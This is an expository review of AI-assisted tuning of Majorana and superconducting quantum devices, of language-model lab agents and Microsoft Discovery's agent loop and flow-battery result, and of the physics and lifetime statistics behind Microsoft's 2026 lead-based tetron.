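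A mainly Delft-based team, van Driel, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Platform Autonomous Control of Minimal Kitaev Chains*, automated the search for this sweet spot. (Leo Kouwenhoven, who led the retracted 2018 work, is a co-author.) Their program measures a map of conductance against the voltages on the two dots, and a neural network uses the map to estimate

$$\frac{t-\Delta}{t+\Delta}$$

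which is zero at the sweet spot. A standard optimisation routine then changes the voltage on the superconducting link to bring this number closer to zero, and the program measures again, up to 25 times. The network learned from 6,000 simulated maps and 75 real ones. The real maps came from a device of a different design, so none of the training data came from the nanowire on which the team tested the program.

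Without a magnetic field, 67.6% of runs ended within 1.5 millivolts of a sweet spot and 80.9% within 4.5 millivolts, typically in 45 minutes or less. The errors followed a pattern, with most runs from one starting voltage settling at the same wrong place. In a 0.15-tesla field, the share within about 1.6 millivolts fell to 45.7%. The team attributes this to a weaker interaction between the dots, which the training data hardly covered. Microsoft ran its 2025 tetron at 2.3 tesla, so a program for tetrons would have to work reliably in much stronger fields.

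Van Driel and colleagues say that their program is generally faster than tuning by hand, but they don't report how long a person takes. Apart from the two voltages it scans for each map, the program controls only one, on the superconducting link. People had already formed and tuned the dots, which the team says takes a significant amount of time.

Two dots are also far too few for topological protection. According to the 2025 review *Novel qubits in hybrid semiconductor-superconductor nanostructures*, even three-dot chains are still far from the length at which it should appear, and chains of five or ten dots would be very hard to tune. Van Driel and colleagues propose to tune such chains one pair at a time. A chain of $N$ dots has only $N-1$ links to balance, so the work would grow in proportion to the length instead of exponentially. In *Machine-learned tuning of artificial Kitaev chains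 from tunneling-spectroscopy measurements* (2024), Benestad, Tsintzis and colleagues instead adjust all the dots at once, using signals from an extra sensor dot at each end. This worked consistently for two and three dots, but only in simulation.

A program can also tune directly for resistance to noise, the property that makes Majorana modes useful, rather than for a pattern in the conductance that usually accompanies it. *Machine-learned tuning to protected states by probing noise resilience* (2025) proposes varying the dots' energies slightly and looking for the settings at which the chain's lowest energy changes least.

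### Language-model agents in the laboratory

The programs described so far use conventional optimisation and machine learning. Each part does a narrow job, such as recognising a pattern in a map or raising a score that the physicists have defined. These parts run quickly and need little computing power, but people have to combine them into a procedure and anticipate what might go wrong. A language-model agent can take over some of this work by choosing the next routine itself, even after a step has failed.

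*Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the Beijing agent, the fastest used on a large chip. The chip has 112 superconducting qubits, which are small circuits that respond to microwave pulses. Calibrating them means finding each qubit's frequency, the right pulse strength and the best way to read the result. This is easier to divide into standard steps than the search for a topological phase.

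The agent learned from human experts, who first supervised every step on a one-qubit chip. A language model turned the successful sequences into reusable procedures. The agent then ran these on a 16-qubit chip and asked for help when it met an unfamiliar fault, and the solutions became part of the procedures. The procedures include numerical standards that a result must meet before the agent can save it. The team moved to the 112-qubit chip only after these stages, and the run there took 4.7 hours, including time to reconnect cables by hand.

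Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the whole chip. They also timed the agent and an expert on the same 16 randomly chosen qubits. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert 3.8, and their results agreed for 14 of the 16. This test is much better evidence than the estimate, even with only one expert. But it compares the agent with a person, so it measures the benefit of automation as a whole and not the language model's share of it. Xu and colleagues attribute the speed-up mainly to the agent working without breaks and diagnosing faults quickly. The comparison excludes the time that experts spent developing the procedures.

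*Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented k-agents, a system in which several language-model agents divide the work. On three qubits of a 16-qubit chip, the agents spent three hours looking for a microwave frequency and strength that would link two qubits, and found a working combination for less than five dollars in model fees. The team had given them rules of thumb that physicists use, such as moving away from a qubit's own frequency after a failure. The agents wrote code faster than people but took longer to inspect each result, so overall they were about as efficient as people. Cao and colleagues think the agents' advantage over Bayesian optimisation is that they can run a whole procedure, while an optimiser adjusts particular numbers within it.

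Agents can also keep a machine in working order as its settings drift. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, used one for 90 days on a machine whose qubits are individual atoms held by laser light. The agent carried out more than 850 tasks, from single checks to full rounds of maintenance. It chose the steps and judged the results, while ordinary software controlled the timing and enforced safety limits. They did not compare the agent's decisions, or the human effort it saved, with normal operation, so the experiment is evidence that an agent can keep working over a long period, but not that it works faster. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes a similar division of labour between agent and software.

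*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could interpret its measurements correctly by asking it to work out how the layers in two graphene devices were stacked. The agent's answers matched those an expert had already recorded, which neither the agent nor its operator knew. The team then removed the laboratory's measurement guides and reference material, leaving only the software tools, and repeated the test on one device with two different models. One model gave the wrong answer, and the other gave the right one but relied partly on claims that its data did not support. Two devices are a small sample, but the result fits with the Beijing experiment, where the agent also depended on knowledge that experts had written down for it.

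### Operating points and materials

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the agent and an expert tuned the same chip, so comparing their results helps separate the effects of tuning from those of the hardware. The median time for a qubit to lose its energy was nearly the same, at 96.2 microseconds with the agent's settings and 95.7 with the expert's. Qubits kept their phase for 7.9 microseconds with the agent's settings and 14.4 with the expert's. The expert had set each qubit to the point where magnetic noise disturbs it least, while the agent had only come close. Carlsson and colleagues found a larger spread in phase lifetimes, which varied by a factor of six between settings of one device.

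Good tuning can therefore make some measured lifetimes several times longer without any change to the chip. It may matter even more for Majorana devices. *AI-enhanced tuning of quantum dot Hamiltonians toward Majorana modes* (2026) notes that small errors in the settings of a Kitaev chain can destroy the topological gap. It also says that earlier machine-learning methods compensated for some of the disorder in nanowires. But tuning cannot change the materials in a finished chip, so it cannot remove a defect or replace aluminium with lead.

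Faster tuning could still lead to better materials indirectly. A laboratory that can tune a device in two days instead of a month can test many more devices, and so learn sooner which way of making them works best. Schuff and colleagues suggest using automated tuning to guide fabrication, although they ran their program on only one device.

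## May 2025 to June 2026: how Microsoft Discovery works and what else it has produced

The tuning programs from Oxford, Delft and Beijing each do one job on a finished device, while Microsoft Discovery is a commercial cloud service for whole research projects, including the choice of materials. Microsoft announced it at its Build conference on 19 May 2025 and let selected customers try it. The company widened access on 22 April 2026 and opened it to all organisations on 2 June, calling it a "production-ready platform", according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Discovery Hits GA* (2026). The quantum team is only one of its users, and the results from chemistry and engineering are in some respects better documented than the quantum team's.

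### Agents, tasks and the engine's loop

Each agent on Discovery has instructions for one kind of work and access to suitable tools. Researchers write the instructions in ordinary language, so a chemist can set up an agent to review literature or run simulations without programming. *How MS Discovery Is Empowering Scientists to Do More* (sameeraman, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team divided the work among six agents for a mining organisation that wanted better oxidants. One agent interpreted the researcher's request and another planned the steps. The next two prepared the molecule files and ran thousands of quantum-mechanical simulations in parallel. The last two used the results to predict how strongly each molecule would oxidise and wrote a summary. The scientists still chose which molecules to test and how to use the results.

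A program called the Discovery Engine coordinates the agents. People give it tasks, each with a description, a list of other tasks that must finish first and the requirements a good result must meet. Microsoft documents a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The engine reviews all the tasks and finds those that are ready to start.
2. It picks an agent for each one and starts the work.
3. It checks each result against the requirements.
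4. If a result fails, the engine tries again, perhaps with a different approach. After several failures it hands the task to a person.
5. It adds tasks where it finds gaps, takes in any notes people have left and returns to the first step.

Microsoft describes the same process in scientific terms, as a loop of evidence, hypothesis, execution and analysis. One round can take hours or days. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for existing drugs against a disease, variants that bind more strongly to a protein, and a way to make the best ones. The engine has to do these in order, because it cannot look for variants before it has the list of drugs.

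The third step is the most vulnerable because a language model does the checking, and its checks can only be as strict as the requirements people write. Microsoft acknowledges that if people write none, a task may pass without a meaningful check or keep repeating.

### Documents, computing power and human review

Agents find background knowledge in the Bookshelf, which turns a team's documents into searchable knowledge bases. According to Microsoft, each knowledge base contains a vector database and a knowledge graph. The vector database finds passages close in meaning to a question, even if the wording differs. The knowledge graph stores relationships, such as those between a compound, a measurement and the hypothesis the measurement supports, so an agent can connect facts from different documents.

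The agents run calculations with ordinary scientific software on Microsoft's cloud computers, using a part of the platform that Microsoft calls the Supercomputer, which gives them access to thousands of processor cores. Microsoft says agents can also operate laboratory instruments and robots under human supervision, with controls that include audit trails and checkpoints. Administrators can restrict what each user may see or change. InfoQ's *Microsoft Discovery Reaches GA on Azure* reported that results come with citations and confidence scores, so a scientist can trace where a conclusion came from.

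Microsoft warns that users may trust the output too readily and that small errors can build up over repeated cycles, a problem it calls "loop drift". It advises against using the platform where people cannot review the key decisions. It also says that answers can get worse in very long conversations, or when the system has too many agents to choose from. Yet in its guide to the engine, Microsoft tells users to step away for a few hours and trust the agents to explore. The team therefore largely decides how much checking a project gets, and may also have to switch on the diagnostic logs itself.

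### Language models and the desktop app

During the preview, Discovery used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, among other models. The engine's documentation now lists GPT-5.4 as the default for new projects. The engine needs this model to check results and will not start without it, but individual agents can use other models, including a customer's own.

The desktop app, which Microsoft released as a preview on 2 June 2026, has the same engine, agents and Bookshelf in a smaller form. It is free to download for Windows, but it requires an account with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI programming assistant, and uses that account's credits. According to Microsoft, the app serves one person, does its computing on that person's machine and cannot connect directly to company data. The cloud service supports teams and large simulations, charges for the computing they use, and includes formal support and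 compliance controls. Users can move their agents from the app to the cloud, but only manually.

### A flow-battery question, followed through the loop

The best-documented result from Discovery is a molecule for flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. Pumps push the liquids through a cell, where molecules on the negative side take up electrons during charging and release them during discharge. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Microsoft, Yale University and two other laboratories used Discovery to look for a better molecule for the negative side.

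The team started with a published molecule that has a rigid core, benzo[c]cinnoline, and sulfonate groups that help it dissolve. They asked the engine to improve on it by attaching other groups to the core. They wanted a reduction potential, the voltage at which the molecule takes up electrons, between −1.2 and −0.3 volts on the standard scale. Within this range, a more negative value gives a higher battery voltage. The molecule also had to survive in strongly alkaline water, dissolve to about 10 millimoles per litre (mM) and take fewer than five steps to make.

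The engine had one agent to propose molecules, one to score them and one to work out how to make them. Their tools included machine-learning models that predicted potential and solubility. In the first round the engine pursued four hypotheses in parallel. One was that a solubilising group would change the potential less if a short linker separated it from the core. This led to compound 3, which has a phosphonate group and a predicted solubility of 20 mM, compared with less than 1 mM for the bare core.

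The second round produced nothing better. For the third, the engine had planned a library of 40 to 60 molecules, but limits on its use of the language model reduced this to six close relatives of compound 3. The engine considered 17 candidates in all and recommended four.

People carried out the work from this point. Chemists synthesised compound 3, which they judged the easiest of the four to make, and the Yale group measured its potential at −0.895 volts, about 130 millivolts better than the published molecule. But when the group swept the voltage down and back, the current showed two peaks on the way back instead of one, a sign that the molecule did not release its electrons cleanly. None of the engine's prediction tools could have predicted this.

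The team gave the engine the graphs and ran it three times. It proposed three possible causes: hydroxide from the solution attaching to the molecule, protons rearranging within it, or potassium ions pairing with the phosphonate group. It also proposed nine experiments to tell these apart, and the team carried out the three it had ranked highest. Changing the sweep speed or the hydroxide concentration barely affected the ratio of the two peaks, but replacing potassium with lithium or sodium changed it. This pointed to ion pairing, although it did not rule out proton rearrangement. The engine had recommended replacing the phosphonate group with a sulfonate, which should pair more weakly. The chemists made this version, compound 20, and at low concentration the second peak disappeared.

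| Measurement | Published molecule | Compound 3 | Compound 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction potential (volts) | −0.762 | −0.895 | −0.854 |
| Solubility in alkaline solution (mM) | 500 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Return peak current as a share of the forward peak | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Charge recovered as a share of charge put in | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Compound 20 is not clearly a better battery material overall. Its 92-millivolt gain adds roughly a tenth to the test cell's voltage, but it is about nine times less soluble than the published molecule. If both molecules carry the same charge, a litre of saturated solution would store only about an eighth as much energy. The team had allowed this trade-off by telling the engine that solubility was secondary. The return peak is still weaker than the published molecule's, and a second peak reappears at higher concentrations, probably because the molecules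 clump together. Durability looks more promising. In a 250-hour test in alkaline solution, the cell lost 0.41% of its capacity per day, compared with 0.74% reported for the published molecule in a similar cell.

### How much the engine contributed to the battery result

Cheng and colleagues are mainly interested in whether the engine can judge when to trust its tools. Their main example is the model that predicted reduction potentials, which the engine first relied on and later stopped using as a filter. This was the right decision, since the model's predictions for compounds 3 and 20 were both wrong by about 1.1 volts. But the engine had begun to doubt the model after comparing it with an incorrect figure in the team's instructions, which it treated as an experimental fact. The team had given the potential of similar molecules as about 0.7 volts, apparently leaving out a minus sign. This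 made the model's error look like 2.7 volts, roughly twice its real size. The engine had also spent part of the second round trying to raise the potential, which would have lowered the battery's voltage.

The engine missed another error that affected its choice of molecule. A synthesis-planning program suggested making compound 3 in two steps, but the route started from quinoline, which has a different core. The agent that reviewed the route flagged possible side products but missed the wrong starting material. The real synthesis took five steps, one more than the team's limit. By then the engine had set aside two rival molecules, partly because their predicted routes had more than five steps.

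Microsoft gives much of the credit for the final design to the engine's memory. In a post on Microsoft's *discovery engine* page, Jake Smith, Karin Strauss and William Chappell write that none of the second round's explorations produced a suitable candidate, while four of the third round's six did. They attribute the improvement to the Bookshelf's record of what had failed. That record may have helped, but the third round was also easier because the engine made only small changes to its best molecule. Nobody repeated the search without the memory to see how much it mattered.

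Cheng and colleagues ran one controlled comparison, against ExLLM, a program that uses a language model to generate new molecules from the best existing ones. Each system had six attempts to maximise a computed score, with 500 evaluations per attempt. When the systems received only the scores, ExLLM's best molecules averaged 0.586 and Discovery's 0.544. When they also received the target values, ExLLM averaged 0.607 and Discovery 0.599. Discovery was ahead on the average of its ten best molecules, at 0.578 to 0.543, but its results varied so much between attempts that six are too few to establish a lead. Chemists had also made three molecules designed by an older version of ExLLM. The molecules barely dissolved, although two were more reversible than compound 20.

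The laboratory measurements are the strongest part of the study. Scientists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) independently repeated the synthesis and the voltage sweeps. They are co-authors and Microsoft paid for the work, but most company demonstrations have no confirmation from a second laboratory. The engine also did useful scientific work, especially in suggesting the experiments that led to compound 20. The study doesn't show how much time it saved, because there was no comparison with chemists working on the same problem without it.

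### The datacentre coolant

Microsoft's first showcase for Discovery was a liquid for cooling computers by immersion. Existing coolants often contain PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that regulators increasingly want to ban. Microsoft's researchers used AI models and simulations to find a promising alternative in about 200 hours, according to Microsoft's *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* (2025). In VentureBeat's *Microsoft just launched an AI that discovered a new chemical*, Microsoft executive Jason Zander said they screened 367,000 molecules.

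The 200 hours cover only the search by computer. A partner then took up to four months to make the liquid. Microsoft tested some of the liquid's main properties, which it says matched the predictions, and used it to cool a graphics processor running a video game. This shows that the liquid can carry away heat, but a datacentre coolant also has to be safe, affordable and stable for years. Microsoft described the project as "only an experiment", and its announcement did not include the molecule's structure or the measured values.

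Microsoft says the same process would otherwise have taken months or years, but it did not time a conventional search. It is also unclear how much the agents did. In one passage the company credits models and simulation tools that "will be available" on Discovery, which suggests that the researchers may have used the components before the finished platform existed. A conventional program can also score a long list of molecules quickly, without a language-model agent. Microsoft later described the flow-battery molecule as its first complete result validated by laboratory measurements, which implies that the coolant had not reached that standard.

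### What customers report

Most of the other examples come from customers' statements in Microsoft's announcements. The most specific example is the design of a cooling fan for Microsoft's own Surface computers. Engineers used Discovery agents to generate and compare thousands of shapes, and Microsoft says this cut weeks of work to days. The agents relied on software from PhysicsX that uses AI to estimate the results of slow physical simulations, so some of the saving, possibly most of it, must come from faster simulation.

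BHP, a mining company, is using Discovery to look for better ways to dissolve copper out of ore. Microsoft says this takes months instead of years, while BHP's head of innovation says a small number of options "could one day be deployed". Syensqo, a chemicals company, is working on heat-transfer fluids for semiconductor factories. Its chief executive reports an effect on revenue growth but gives no figures. The account of the six agents at the mining organisation contains no timings, only an estimate that the work would have taken one researcher days.

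Other customers describe plans. The drug company GSK sees an "opportunity" to test molecules faster, and Ginkgo Bioworks says that researchers will soon be able to send experiments from Discovery to its automated laboratory. Georgia Tech is exploring whether agents can help establish if the amino acid histidine could have formed before life began. These statements are evidence that organisations find the platform worth trying, but only weak evidence that it speeds up research, because Microsoft chose which to publish and none comes with data that outsiders could check.

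### Microsoft's tests and the lack of outside evaluation

No outside organization appears to have published an evaluation of Discovery as a whole. During the preview, Microsoft tested whether the platform refused harmful requests and stayed faithful to its sources, but has described the methods without giving the scores. Neither test measures whether the agents reach correct scientific conclusions.

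The scores for CLIO, the reasoning method behind the engine, are more informative. CLIO explores several lines of thought and compares them. Microsoft's *Self-adaptive reasoning for science* reports that in an early test it raised GPT-4.1's score on difficult biology and medicine questions from 8.55% to 22.37%. In September 2026 the company published results from Agent's Last Exam, a public set of long professional tasks such as molecular simulation and medical-image analysis. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that the engine with CLIO scored 75.2% in physical sciences, 64.6% in life sciences and 61.6% in health and medicine, compared with 66.6%, 60.8% and 57.2% for the best competing agents.

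People outside Microsoft wrote these tasks, but Microsoft ran the test itself and reported results for only three of the 13 subject areas. The full set has 152 public tasks, or about 12 per area, so a four-point lead in an area of average size equals about half a task. The engine could also switch between models and try several approaches to each task within the five-hour limit, and Microsoft does not say how much extra computing this took. The scores make it plausible that Discovery is at least as good as other leading agents at well-defined scientific tasks. However, none of the three areas specifically tests tuning or fabricating quantum devices, and results on tasks that take at most five hours are limited evidence of how well Discovery would do in research that takes years.

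## June 2026: the lead-based device and the 20-second measurement

Microsoft's team measured the Majorana 2 device with electrical signals, and anyone can judge the measurement without knowing how much the AI agents contributed to the device. The team reported it in *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, dated 4 June, two days after the announcement. In one wire of one tetron, the parity flipped spontaneously about once every 22 seconds, compared with about once every 12 milliseconds in the aluminium tetron of 2025.

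### Lead, gallium antimonide and a mixed quantum well

The biggest change was the superconductor. The team replaced aluminium with a layer of lead 10 nanometres thick. At that thickness, lead has an energy gap of about 1,300 µeV, against about 300 µeV for aluminium. A larger gap in the metal allows a larger induced gap in the wire underneath. With no magnetic field, the induced gap was about 570 µeV, compared with 129 µeV in one of Microsoft's aluminium devices.

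Nayak told reporters that using lead "sounds like a crazy idea, actually", according to Scientific American, because people generally try to keep it out of things. Specialists had known its advantages for some time. Kanne, Marnauza and colleagues (2020), in *Epitaxial Pb on InAs nanowires*, reported indium arsenide wires with a lead coating, made mostly at the University of Copenhagen. The gap was 1,250 µeV and the coating stayed superconducting up to about 7 kelvin, both more than four times the values for the best aluminium devices. The gap also stayed almost free of unwanted states up to 8.5 tesla, the strongest field available in their refrigerator. The researchers had assessed a dozen other superconducting elements on paper and concluded that lead was the best match for indium arsenide. It can grow as a single crystal along the whole wire, while aluminium grows in two or four orientations.

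Such a film is hard to make. Kanne and colleagues deposited the lead at about 120 kelvin and got better films when they kept the wires cold for roughly ten more hours, because a thin lead film can break up into droplets as it warms. They also coated wires that had grown one at a time, whereas Microsoft has to pattern its wires on a flat wafer to make millions of them. Microsoft says it took years to overcome the trade-offs of using lead, but does not list them.

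One drawback of the larger induced gap is that the device needs a stronger magnetic field to enter the topological phase. If nothing else changes, a gap 4.4 times as large needs a field 4.4 times as strong. Lead can withstand such fields. The team recorded its main tuning data at 3.8 tesla, compared with 2.3 tesla for the aluminium tetron.

The team also changed the layers below the lead, growing them on a crystal of gallium antimonide. Its atoms have nearly the same spacing as those in the layers above, which reduces the strain and defects that a mismatch would cause. Layers grown on gallium antimonide can also have stronger spin-orbit coupling, the effect of an electron's motion on its spin, than layers grown on the alternative, indium phosphide. Spin-orbit coupling, disorder and the superconductor's own gap largely determine how big the topological gap can be.

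The electrons move in a very thin layer called a quantum well. In the new device, this consists of 6 nanometres of indium arsenide and 2 nanometres of a mixture in which antimony replaces a fifth of the arsenic to further increase the spin-orbit coupling. A barrier layer separates the well from the lead. It has to be thin enough for the wire to acquire a large gap from the lead, but if it is too thin, the lead weakens both the spin-orbit coupling and the electrons' response to the magnetic field.

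Tests on the bare material suggest it is cleaner than before. Mobility, a measure of how easily electrons move through a material, exceeded 350,000 cm²/Vs in a test well. The team had reported values typically above 60,000 and sometimes above 100,000 for the aluminium tetron's material. The comparison is loose because the new figure comes from a well buried deeper than the one in a working tetron. A more relevant test used 14 narrow wires with lead on top. The team calculated from the way conductance fell with length that an electron can spread over more than a micrometre before disorder traps it. In a perfectly clean wire, the tails of the Majorana modes would fade over about a tenth of a micrometre, so the team concludes that the topological phase should survive the remaining disorder. But the tetron's wires are 3.5 micrometres long, and disorder could still have some effect over that distance.

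### What the gaps mean at 50 millikelvin

A gap protects against heat only if it is large compared with the thermal energy, which is Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ times the temperature. At 50 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, the temperature the team uses in one of its own estimates, this is

$$k_B T \approx 86.2\ \mu\text{eV per kelvin} \times 0.05\ \text{kelvin} \approx 4.3\ \mu\text{eV}$$

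| Gap | Aluminium device | Lead device | Increase | Lead device, in units of thermal energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting film | 300 µeV | 1,300 µeV | 4.3 times | 302 |
| Induced in the wire at zero field | 129 µeV | 570 µeV | 4.4 times | 132 |
| Topological gap | 30 µeV | 70 µeV | 2.3 times | 16 |

The topological gap is much smaller than the other two and grew by a smaller factor, but even a modest increase can greatly reduce errors caused by heat. The likelihood that heat supplies an energy $\Delta$ falls roughly as $e^{-\Delta/k_BT}$. This factor is about one in 1,000 for 30 µeV and about one in 11 million for 70 µeV, so these errors should become some 10,000 times rarer.

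According to *Dynamics of Majorana tetron qubits under quasiparticle poisoning*, this exponential protection applies only to quasiparticles in thermal equilibrium. This condition matters for the 20-second result because it excludes electrons that enter from metal contacts outside the superconductor and quasiparticles produced when something other than heat breaks electron pairs.

The 70 µeV figure comes from a separate test wire, three micrometres long, on which the team ran the Topological Gap Protocol. The team does not give a topological gap for the tetron whose lifetime it measured. The figure describes the best fifth of the settings in the region that passed, so a typical setting has a smaller gap. The 30 µeV for aluminium is the same kind of figure, so the ratio is fair. The passing region covered more than twice the range of voltage and field that it had in aluminium, and the conductance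 peaks at both ends of the wire persisted over a field range of more than half a tesla. These results are evidence that the material improved, at least by the protocol's standards.

### An array of four tetrons

That tetron belongs to a block of four, which Microsoft intends to repeat across a chip. The team mentions a 12-qubit array as one possible extension. Each tetron has two lead strips 35 nanometres wide, connected by a bridge a micrometre long and only 20 nanometres wide. Because the bridge is narrower, the voltages that leave a few electrons in the semiconductor under the strips remove all of them under the bridge. The bridge then behaves as an ordinary superconductor, connecting the strips without having Majorana modes of its own.

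Three layers of electrodes control the block. The first sets the number of electrons in the wires. The second opens and closes the junctions between wires and quantum dots, and so determines which loops exist at any moment. The third controls the dots used to read the parity. Each tetron touches five dots and shares three of them with its neighbour above or below. The team plans to use these shared dots to measure two qubits jointly.

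Two of the four tetrons are grounded and two are floating, meaning that they are isolated. In a joint measurement, at least one of the two islands must be floating, because the method relies on the energy needed to add an electron to an isolated island. This energy also helps keep out stray electrons. The team measured a grounded tetron, which lacks this protection, and expects that floating ones may do even better. However, the protection only works against electrons arriving from outside, and radiation can still break an electron pair within the island.

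Quantum Computing Report's launch article, *Microsoft announces an improved Majorana qubit design*, noted that the company was still characterising the new design. This is consistent with the technical paper, which covers a four-qubit block but reports tuning data and a lifetime from only a single wire.

### Finding the operating point with radio signals

The Topological Gap Protocol cannot easily tune an array like this one. It is slow, and it needs a current through the whole wire and a third contact to ground, which a floating tetron does not have. The team therefore developed a method that uses only the quantum dots at the two ends of a wire and the radio-frequency signals that read them.

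The quantity they want is $E_M$, the energy splitting that appears when the two Majorana modes of a wire overlap. With a topological gap 16 times the thermal energy, they expect this overlap to limit the qubit more than heat does. The measurement works as follows:

1. The team sweeps the voltage on one dot, the reader, until its energy matches that of the lowest state in the wire. An electron can then move back and forth between them, and the reflected radio signal shows a peak.
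2. At every point of the sweep, they step the voltage on the dot at the other end, the injector, so that it pushes one electron into the wire and then takes it back. This switches the wire between even and odd parity.
3. They compare where the peak appears for each parity. If the two parities have different energies, the peak moves.
4. They swap the two dots' roles and repeat the measurement from the opposite end.

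The size of the shift follows from a simple model with one state in the wire and one level on the reading dot. Let $\delta$ be the dot's energy relative to the point where it would match a state of zero energy, $t_P$ the strength of the link between dot and wire, and $P$ the parity of the two together, either $+1$ or $-1$. The model has energies $\pm E_P$, with

$$E_P = \sqrt{(\delta + 2PE_M)^2 + 4|t_P|^2}$$

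The signal is strongest where $E_P$ is smallest, which happens when the first bracket is zero, at $\delta(P) = -2PE_M$. For odd parity the peak is therefore at $+2E_M$ and for even parity at $-2E_M$. They are $4E_M$ apart, so

$$E_M = \frac{|\delta(-1) - \delta(+1)|}{4}$$

A splitting of 1 µeV separates the peaks by 4 µeV. The team estimates that one millivolt on the electrode changes the dot's energy by 450 µeV, so they have to detect a difference of about 9 microvolts. The smallest voltage step their electronics can make limits the resolution to about 1 µeV, even after they combine up to 15 peaks. That is still much finer than in a conductance measurement, where heat at 50 millikelvin blurs everything below about 7.6 µeV.

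The team then repeated the measurement over a range of magnetic fields and wire voltages, at ten settings of the barrier between wire and dot. They kept only the combinations of field and voltage at which both ends gave a clear signal for at least seven of the ten barrier settings. A state that depends on the details of one barrier usually fails this test. The remaining combinations formed a connected region where the splitting was about as small as the method can detect. The region's exact edges depend on the thresholds the team chose. It also moved by about 200 microvolts over several days, so the settings still need regular correction.

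This makes a good tuning method, but the absence of a shift is ambiguous. The team would see no shift if a wire had two well-separated Majorana modes, or if it had two unrelated ordinary states, one at each end, because an electron added at one end would make no difference at the other. The team expects non-topological states to behave this way at most settings, and notes that its one-state model describes an ordinary Andreev state just as well as a topological one. It presents the method as a complement to the Topological Gap Protocol, for finding places where the splitting is small.

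The measurement also does not establish that the splitting is smaller than it was in aluminium, although the team says it is smaller than typical earlier values. In *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron Device*, the same team used the rate of X flips to infer a splitting of 0.1 to 0.3 µeV in the aluminium tetron, which is already below the new method's resolution of 1 µeV. In that earlier model, the rate of X flips grows as the square of the splitting. The team now suggests that X lifetimes could be more than ten times longer in lead, which would require a splitting about three times smaller, below 0.1 µeV and therefore also too small for the new method to detect. Even a splitting that is small on average can fluctuate with electrical noise, according to *Measurement-induced enhancement of the $X$-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron*.

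### How the team measured the lifetime

The team tuned the wire to a setting where the splitting was smallest, then connected both ends to a long quantum dot through two smaller dots to form the loop for a Z measurement.

A long lifetime makes it harder to check that such a loop works. In aluminium, the parity flipped so often that the team could watch for jumps in the dot's capacitance at each setting. If the parity flips only every 20 seconds, they might have to wait a minute or more at every combination of voltage and flux to tell a working setting from one that doesn't work. They solved this with another injector, a dot outside the loop, which added an electron to the wire and removed it again 500 times a second. The capacitance jumped in step with these pulses at some values of the flux and did not jump at the values in between.

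The pattern repeated every 1.3 ± 0.3 millitesla, while the team expected 1.0 ± 0.3 from the area of the loop. The two values agree within the uncertainties, but less precisely than the corresponding figures for the aluminium tetron. The synchronised jumps are more persuasive, and they are an advance on the earlier experiments, in which the team had to infer that random jumps came from parity. This time the team changed the parity deliberately and saw the instrument respond.

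They then switched the pulses off and recorded the capacitance for long periods, averaging over 200 milliseconds for each point. A program sorted the points into two states. It counted a flip only when the signal moved three quarters of the way from one level to the other, so that slow drift or a noisy point near the middle would not count. Nine recordings, all taken within 10 microvolts of the same wire voltage, contained 324 complete intervals between flips.

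If flips happen at random with a constant rate, the share of intervals longer than a time $t$ should be

$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average lifetime. The data fitted this curve with $\tau = 22 \pm 1$ seconds. A single exponential is what one would expect if isolated, unrelated events cause the flips, such as the arrival of individual quasiparticles. The stated uncertainty is also about right for the amount of data, because the average of 324 random intervals should be accurate to about one part in 18, or 1.2 seconds.

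Multiplying 324 by 22 seconds gives about two hours, so the experiment was fairly short. The ± 1 second covers only the statistical scatter in those two hours. It does not include variation between wires, chips or cooldowns, or show how the lifetime changes away from the chosen voltage.

Microsoft announced that some lifetimes reached a minute. This follows from the same curve and is not a separate achievement. With an average of 22 seconds, about 6.5% of the 324 intervals, or 21, should last longer than 60 seconds, and about 14 should last less than one second.

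If the parity flipped and flipped back within a few milliseconds, the program would miss both flips, because a 200-millisecond average would hardly change. The recordings with the injector provide a partial check, because the team averaged those over only 10 microseconds and the steps in them occur at the rate of the pulses. The team reported looking for faster Z flips in the aluminium tetron at a resolution of one microsecond and finding none, but it reports no such search for the lead device.

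### The arithmetic of "1,000 times"

Nayak compares the new lifetime with a range of one to 12 milliseconds for the older aluminium devices. At 22 seconds, the new lifetime is about 1,800 times as long as 12.4 milliseconds and 22,000 times as long as one millisecond. "More than 1,000 times" is therefore a cautious description of the measured change in this one lifetime.

Factors other than the metal also matter, since both ends of the older range come from aluminium devices. The team says the refrigerator and electronics for the lead device were similar to the earlier ones, but it did not measure a new aluminium device for comparison. Even if the set-up had improved by another factor of ten, the change of materials would still have to account for a factor of about 180. Lead is therefore very probably the main reason for the gain, although its exact share is unknown.

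For a computer, the more useful number is the chance of a flip during one operation. If an operation takes a time $t$, this is

$$p = 1 - e^{-t/\tau} \approx \frac{t}{\tau}$$

At Microsoft's figure of one microsecond per operation, a Z lifetime of 20 to 22 seconds gives a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, or one in 20 million, of a Z flip during an operation. The aluminium tetron's 12-millisecond lifetime gives about $8 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 12,000. Both are far below the usual design assumption of one failure in 1,000, so the aluminium tetron's Z lifetime was already good enough by this measure. Its weak point was its X lifetime of 14.5 microseconds, which gives a nearly 7% chance of an X flip per operation. The team has published no X measurement on the lead device.

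The one-microsecond operation time is also a design figure, and the team did not perform an operation that fast in this experiment. In the aluminium tetron, the team averaged Z readings over 50 microseconds and estimated that about 20 microseconds would be best. In the lead device, the shortest readings shown took 10 microseconds. The chance of a flip during a reading that long is still only about one in two million, so the slower speed hardly affects the conclusion about Z flips.

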